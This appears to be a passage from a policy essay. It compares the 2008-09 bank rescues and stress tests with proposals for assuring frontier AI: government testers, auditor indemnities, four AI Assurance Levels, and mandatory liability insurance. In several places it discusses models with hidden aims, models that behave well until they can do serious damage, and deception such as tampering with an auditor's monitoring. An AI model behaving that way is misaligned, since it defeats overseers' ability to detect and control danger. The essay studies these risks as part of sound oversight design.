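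Capital can also have the opposite effect, because a bank that is no longer in danger can keep doubtful assets for longer. The rescue calmed lenders more than it revived trade in mortgage securities. The extra interest that banks charged each other for one-month loans fell from nearly 3.5 percentage points to 1, still above the level of about half a point before Lehman Brothers failed. But the government began guaranteeing banks' new debt at the same time, so the fall does not show how much the capital achieved. Swagel cites an estimate that most of the benefit to investors came from the guarantees.

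In March 2009 the Treasury returned to the toxic assets with a public-private programme that helped private investors buy them. The investors chose the assets and risked some of their own money, while the government invested alongside them and lent to them on easy terms. Merrill Lynch had attracted Lone Star to its CDOs in much the same way.

Suppose an investor can borrow 85% of the price and owes nothing more if the asset fails to cover the loan. The investor might pay 80 for the asset worth 100 or 30, borrowing 68 and putting in 12. The investor gains 20 if the asset does well and loses 12 if it does badly, an average gain of 4. The seller gets 15 more than the asset's average value of 65, and the lender loses 19 on average. The trade goes ahead without anyone learning more about the asset. In practice the programme was much smaller than the government had planned, and the part meant for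 whole loans never got going.

### The stress tests of 2009

By early 2009 investors still couldn't tell which large banks would survive a deeper recession. From late February, three federal agencies examined the 19 largest bank holding companies together. Bernanke (2009) reported in *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that more than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists took part.

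They asked every bank to estimate its losses over two years in two imagined economies, one in line with forecasts and one considerably worse. They gave all the banks the same guide to likely losses. In the worse economy, for example, expected losses were 21% to 28% on subprime first mortgages and 3% to 4% on prime ones. A bank could use other figures if it had evidence for them, and the examiners checked its estimates against their own.

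In the worse case, the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). Based on their position at the end of 2008, ten of them would have been a combined $185 billion short of the right kind of capital. Asset sales, changes to their existing capital and better earnings had reduced that to $75 billion by May, when the results came out. These banks had a month to write a plan for raising the rest and until November to carry it out. If private investors refused, the Treasury would supply the money.

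Examiners normally keep such findings secret, but this time the Federal Reserve published the method and each bank's results because it thought openness would do more to restore confidence. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that nine of the ten banks raised their capital privately. Only GMAC, a car-finance company, needed more from the Treasury, and the programme created as the backstop made no investments. Officials from banks, rating agencies and regulators told GAO that publication had strengthened confidence.

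The tests may have worked partly because Treasury money was available to support weak banks, which made it safer to publish bad results. GAO notes that some observers were concerned that publishing such results without public money available could cause runs on the weaker banks.

Outsiders could also check the loss estimates later. The estimates covered two years, and half of the range for first mortgages was 3.5% to 4.25%. The banks lost 1.9% on those mortgages in 2009. On credit cards they lost 10.1%, slightly more than half of the two-year range. The tests reduced doubt about banks, but they didn't reopen the market for private mortgage securities.

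### Why buying out the worst assets is expensive

In *Overcoming Adverse Selection*, Tirole (2011) works out how a government could restart a market in which sellers know more than buyers. The government buys the weakest assets, which raises the average quality of the rest, and private buyers return.

Take 100 firms that each own one asset, with values spread evenly from 0 to 100. Only the owner knows an asset's value. Each firm could spend 40 on a project that would bring it 70. But it has no cash and lenders can't claim any of the project's income, so it must sell its asset to raise the 40.

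The project is worth a net 30 to the firm, so the firm will accept up to 30 less than its asset is worth. At a price of 40, firms with assets worth up to 70 want to sell. Those assets are worth 35 on average, so buyers would lose money. Raising the price doesn't help, because the average value of the assets on offer rises more slowly than the price, so no assets sell and no projects go ahead.

Now the government offers 40 to anyone, and the ten firms with assets worth less than 10 accept. The assets worth from 10 to 70 average 40, so private buyers can pay that much for them. Seventy projects go ahead, with a total gain of 2,100. The government pays 400 for assets worth about 50, so it loses about 350.

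The government can't offer the ten firms only the 5 that their assets are worth on average. Its purchases restart the private market, which will pay 40 once enough bad assets have gone, so the firms would hold out for that price. In Tirole's model, the government loses money on every firm that accepts its offer, and the prospect of a rescue gives firms less reason to create good assets.

This contradicts the hope that taxpayers might profit by buying undervalued securities, at least if hidden knowledge caused the freeze. Tirole notes that hidden knowledge is only one possible cause. If buyers had instead run out of cash, a government with plenty of it might have made money.

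Economists also disagree about the best form of help. Philippon and Skreta, in *Optimal Interventions in Markets with Adverse Selection*, find that simple guarantees of firms' debts, rather than purchases of assets or shares, cost the government least. Tirole attributes the difference to their assumption that outsiders can see only a firm's total return, not how much of it came from the old asset. In both theories, the government can't attract only the good firms.

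### A common assessment by government testers

A government can't revive AI auditing by buying up bad audits, because an audit has no resale value. But it could take over the assessments that private auditors find hardest to sell and leave the rest to them.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar division of labour. It compares nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, checks were costly and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, officials help to design the checks, gather evidence and judge it, while private auditors do most of this work for radio equipment.

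Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to be directly involved in safety tests that need access to a model's inner workings. In a large jurisdiction, those bodies might need hundreds of staff. Private firms could audit governance and security, and run tests that need only a model's replies. The study compares who does the auditing in each industry, not how well the auditing works, so it is stronger evidence that this arrangement is feasible than that it would catch more dangerous models.

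If government testers examined every frontier developer with the same methods and published the results together, no developer could choose a lenient assessor, and the testers would not depend on fees. They could also compare evidence across companies, which should make the truth somewhat easier to find. But bank examiners had decades of records on bad loans, while AI testers have no such history for models with hidden aims.

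Testers who can't tell whether a model has hidden aims could borrow a method from the bank examiners, who assumed a severe recession instead of trying to predict one. AI testers could assume that the model will try to cause harm, then ask whether the developer's monitoring and security would stop it. METR has already partly taken this approach with AI agents inside four companies.

A developer that failed an audit would also need a way to recover. It might strengthen its security or restrict who can use the model, much as the ten banks raised capital. If no known safeguard is strong enough, investors can't supply one, and the only remedy may be to withhold the model. If a government published that finding before deciding how to respond, it would alarm customers and leave the danger in place.

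Official testers can be wrong too. If a private auditor wrongly passes a model, another may notice, but hospitals, insurers and regulators that all rely on the same public assessment could all make the same error. Publishing the methods and letting outside researchers repeat some of the tests would reduce that risk.

### Indemnities and limits on liability

A state could instead indemnify auditors, as the British government agreed to do for fire engineers. If an auditor was wrong, victims could still claim damages, and the state would pay some or all of them. A limit on liability would also protect auditors, but victims would bear any losses the auditor no longer had to cover.

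In the invented audit example, an auditor whose tests catch 20% of unsafe models needs a fee of at least $8 million, but the developer will pay only $0.5 million. Suppose the $100 million that a wrong pass costs the auditor is all damages, and the state covers 95% of them. The auditor would then need only $0.4 million, so the developer would buy the audit. The state would pay an average of $7.6 million per audit, and customers would learn no more from a pass than they would without the state's cover.

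The indemnity may also make auditors less careful. Suppose the auditor could spend another $2 million on tests that catch 60% of unsafe models and halve the chance of a wrong pass to 4%. An auditor that bears the full loss cuts its expected loss by $4 million if it runs them. One that bears 5% of the loss cuts it by only $0.2 million, so it will skip the extra tests unless the developer pays for them. The developer has little reason to pay if its customers can't tell the two kinds of audit apart.

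Brundage and colleagues propose narrower "safe harbours" that would shield auditors' honest work only if they had followed established good practice, and that would not leave a gap in which nobody is liable. This would suit security audits, since a court could compare the auditor's work with a known method. It would be much harder to apply to audits for hidden aims, because experts have not agreed on how to do them.

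Protecting auditors from lawsuits makes the truth easier to find only where fear of being sued had kept competent people from looking. If the protection covers only auditors who give a clear pass or fail, it encourages guessing when they can't know the answer. An indemnity that also covered a well-reasoned disclaimer would let them admit they don't know, although the developer might still not want to pay for that answer.

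### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who can't honestly say that a model is safe may still be able to describe what it checked and how thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues suggest four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Each level requires more time and access than the one below, and supports more confident conclusions.

| Level | Time | What the auditor gets | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
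| AAL-1: limited | Usually a few weeks, at most a few months | Use of several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between policy and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems in areas it did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
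| AAL-3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on computer hardware, surprise inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for anything it can't see from the system. It might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and confirms that customers are using the same model it examined. At AAL-3, it watches training and release decisions as they happen, and someone other than the company must pay for the audit. AAL-4 should convince even a rival government that the company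 is not cheating.

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately, and expected AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers.

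If good tests fail to sell because outsiders think they are poor, levels could correct that belief by giving the tests a trusted label. But the levels mostly describe the auditor's time and access, and nobody knows what share of dangerous models an AAL-2 audit catches. Somebody would also have to check that an audit sold as AAL-2 met the standard. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms.

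The higher levels make some facts easier to find, because the auditor sees more and stays longer. But they mainly guard against mistakes and deception by the company, and a model can mislead both an honest company and its auditor. Brundage and colleagues accept that even at AAL-3, the methods used to align models may have unknown weaknesses. An auditor could therefore do everything AAL-4 requires and correctly report that it still can't tell whether the model has hidden aims.

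A customer would at least learn more from that report than from one that reached no conclusion after three weeks, because they would know that more access and time had not settled the question. Auditors might also be more willing to sign a limited statement, since they would be promising less and a disappointed customer would have fewer grounds to sue. Brundage and colleagues would add conditions so that a conclusion lapses automatically when the developer changes something important.

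Customers may notice only that a model has passed an audit. Developers would then buy the cheapest level of audit and advertise the pass. Requiring developers to print the level and its main blind spots beside any public mention of the audit would help, but only customers who understand the difference between levels will pay for a higher one.

### Making the judge of the risk pay for mistakes

Weil would require every frontier developer to carry liability insurance, and the insurers would replace the auditors that developers hire. Insurers would have reason to assess risk accurately, because they would pay the resulting claims if they underestimated it and lose clients to competitors if they overestimated it. They could employ the same specialists as auditors do, or hire an independent firm that answered to them instead of the developer.

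Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Weil expects AI insurers to behave similarly. They would renew their policies each year and reassess the risk after a big change, such as a new frontier training run. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, so it would not need to judge the models itself.

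Insurance has a large advantage over a certificate because an insurer doesn't have to say whether a model is safe, only what it would charge to cover the harm. If an auditor issues a disclaimer, the insurer can use it to set a higher premium that allows for the doubt. The developer then has a reason to make its model easier to examine.

This works only if the insurer has enough money to cover the damage. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, or $1 billion a year on average. An insurer with $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its own average loss is $10 million a year. Its premium only has to cover 1% of the expected damage, so it has little reason to investigate the rest.

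Weil concedes that no private insurer or group of insurers could cover a loss as large as that from the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. For such extreme risks, Weil writes, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. The proposal therefore changes incentives most for moderately large harms, where auditors can already check more of their conclusions, and least for the catastrophes where an audit freeze is most likely.

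Weil suggests several additions. Insurers could have to disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones, though before a catastrophe happened, it would be hard to prove in court that an assessment of its risk was false. Developers could share the cost of any disaster that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident, which would give each company a reason to watch its rivals. The government could also share extreme losses, as it does for terrorism, where the law caps total payouts at $100 billion a year. Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, which would pass some of the loss to investors. These measures would all increase the money available after a disaster, but an insurer couldn't use them to work out how likely a disaster is.

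The same precautions often prevent both small and large disasters. Stronger security against theft and closer monitoring of AI agents would reduce both ordinary claims and the chance of a catastrophe. An insurer that demanded these precautions to reduce its smaller losses would also protect the public from some of the larger ones. The overlap is weakest for a model that behaves well until it can do serious damage, because the insurer would see few small claims beforehand.

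*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes compulsory insurance for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Trout works for AIUC, an AI insurance company that could gain from such a law, although the company did not fund the article. Insurance can make a company less careful because somebody else pays for its accidents, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's supervision more than offsets this. Insurers have sometimes funded safety research and enforced strict rules, but they have also underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information.

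Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual, which its customers own together. One developer's accident would cost the others money, and none could shop for a more lenient insurer. Trout would also bar a developer from meeting the duty to insure through an insurer it owned alone. Having a single insurer conflicts with Weil's hope that competition will keep prices accurate. Trout's worry seems better founded for rare disasters, because an insurer that charges too little can collect premiums for decades before anyone discovers the mistake. But a mutual run by six developers might be slow to impose expensive rules on its own members.

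Compulsory insurance could fund more investigation and collect records of accidents and near misses from several companies, but it wouldn't supply a test for hidden aims. If insurers decided they couldn't price the risk, they might refuse to sell, and a developer without cover could not legally operate. Weil accepts that an unaffordable premium may rightly force a company to slow down. But a refusal based on ignorance would stop careful developers as well as reckless ones, unless the government agreed to act as insurer of last resort, in which case it would have to decide what to charge.
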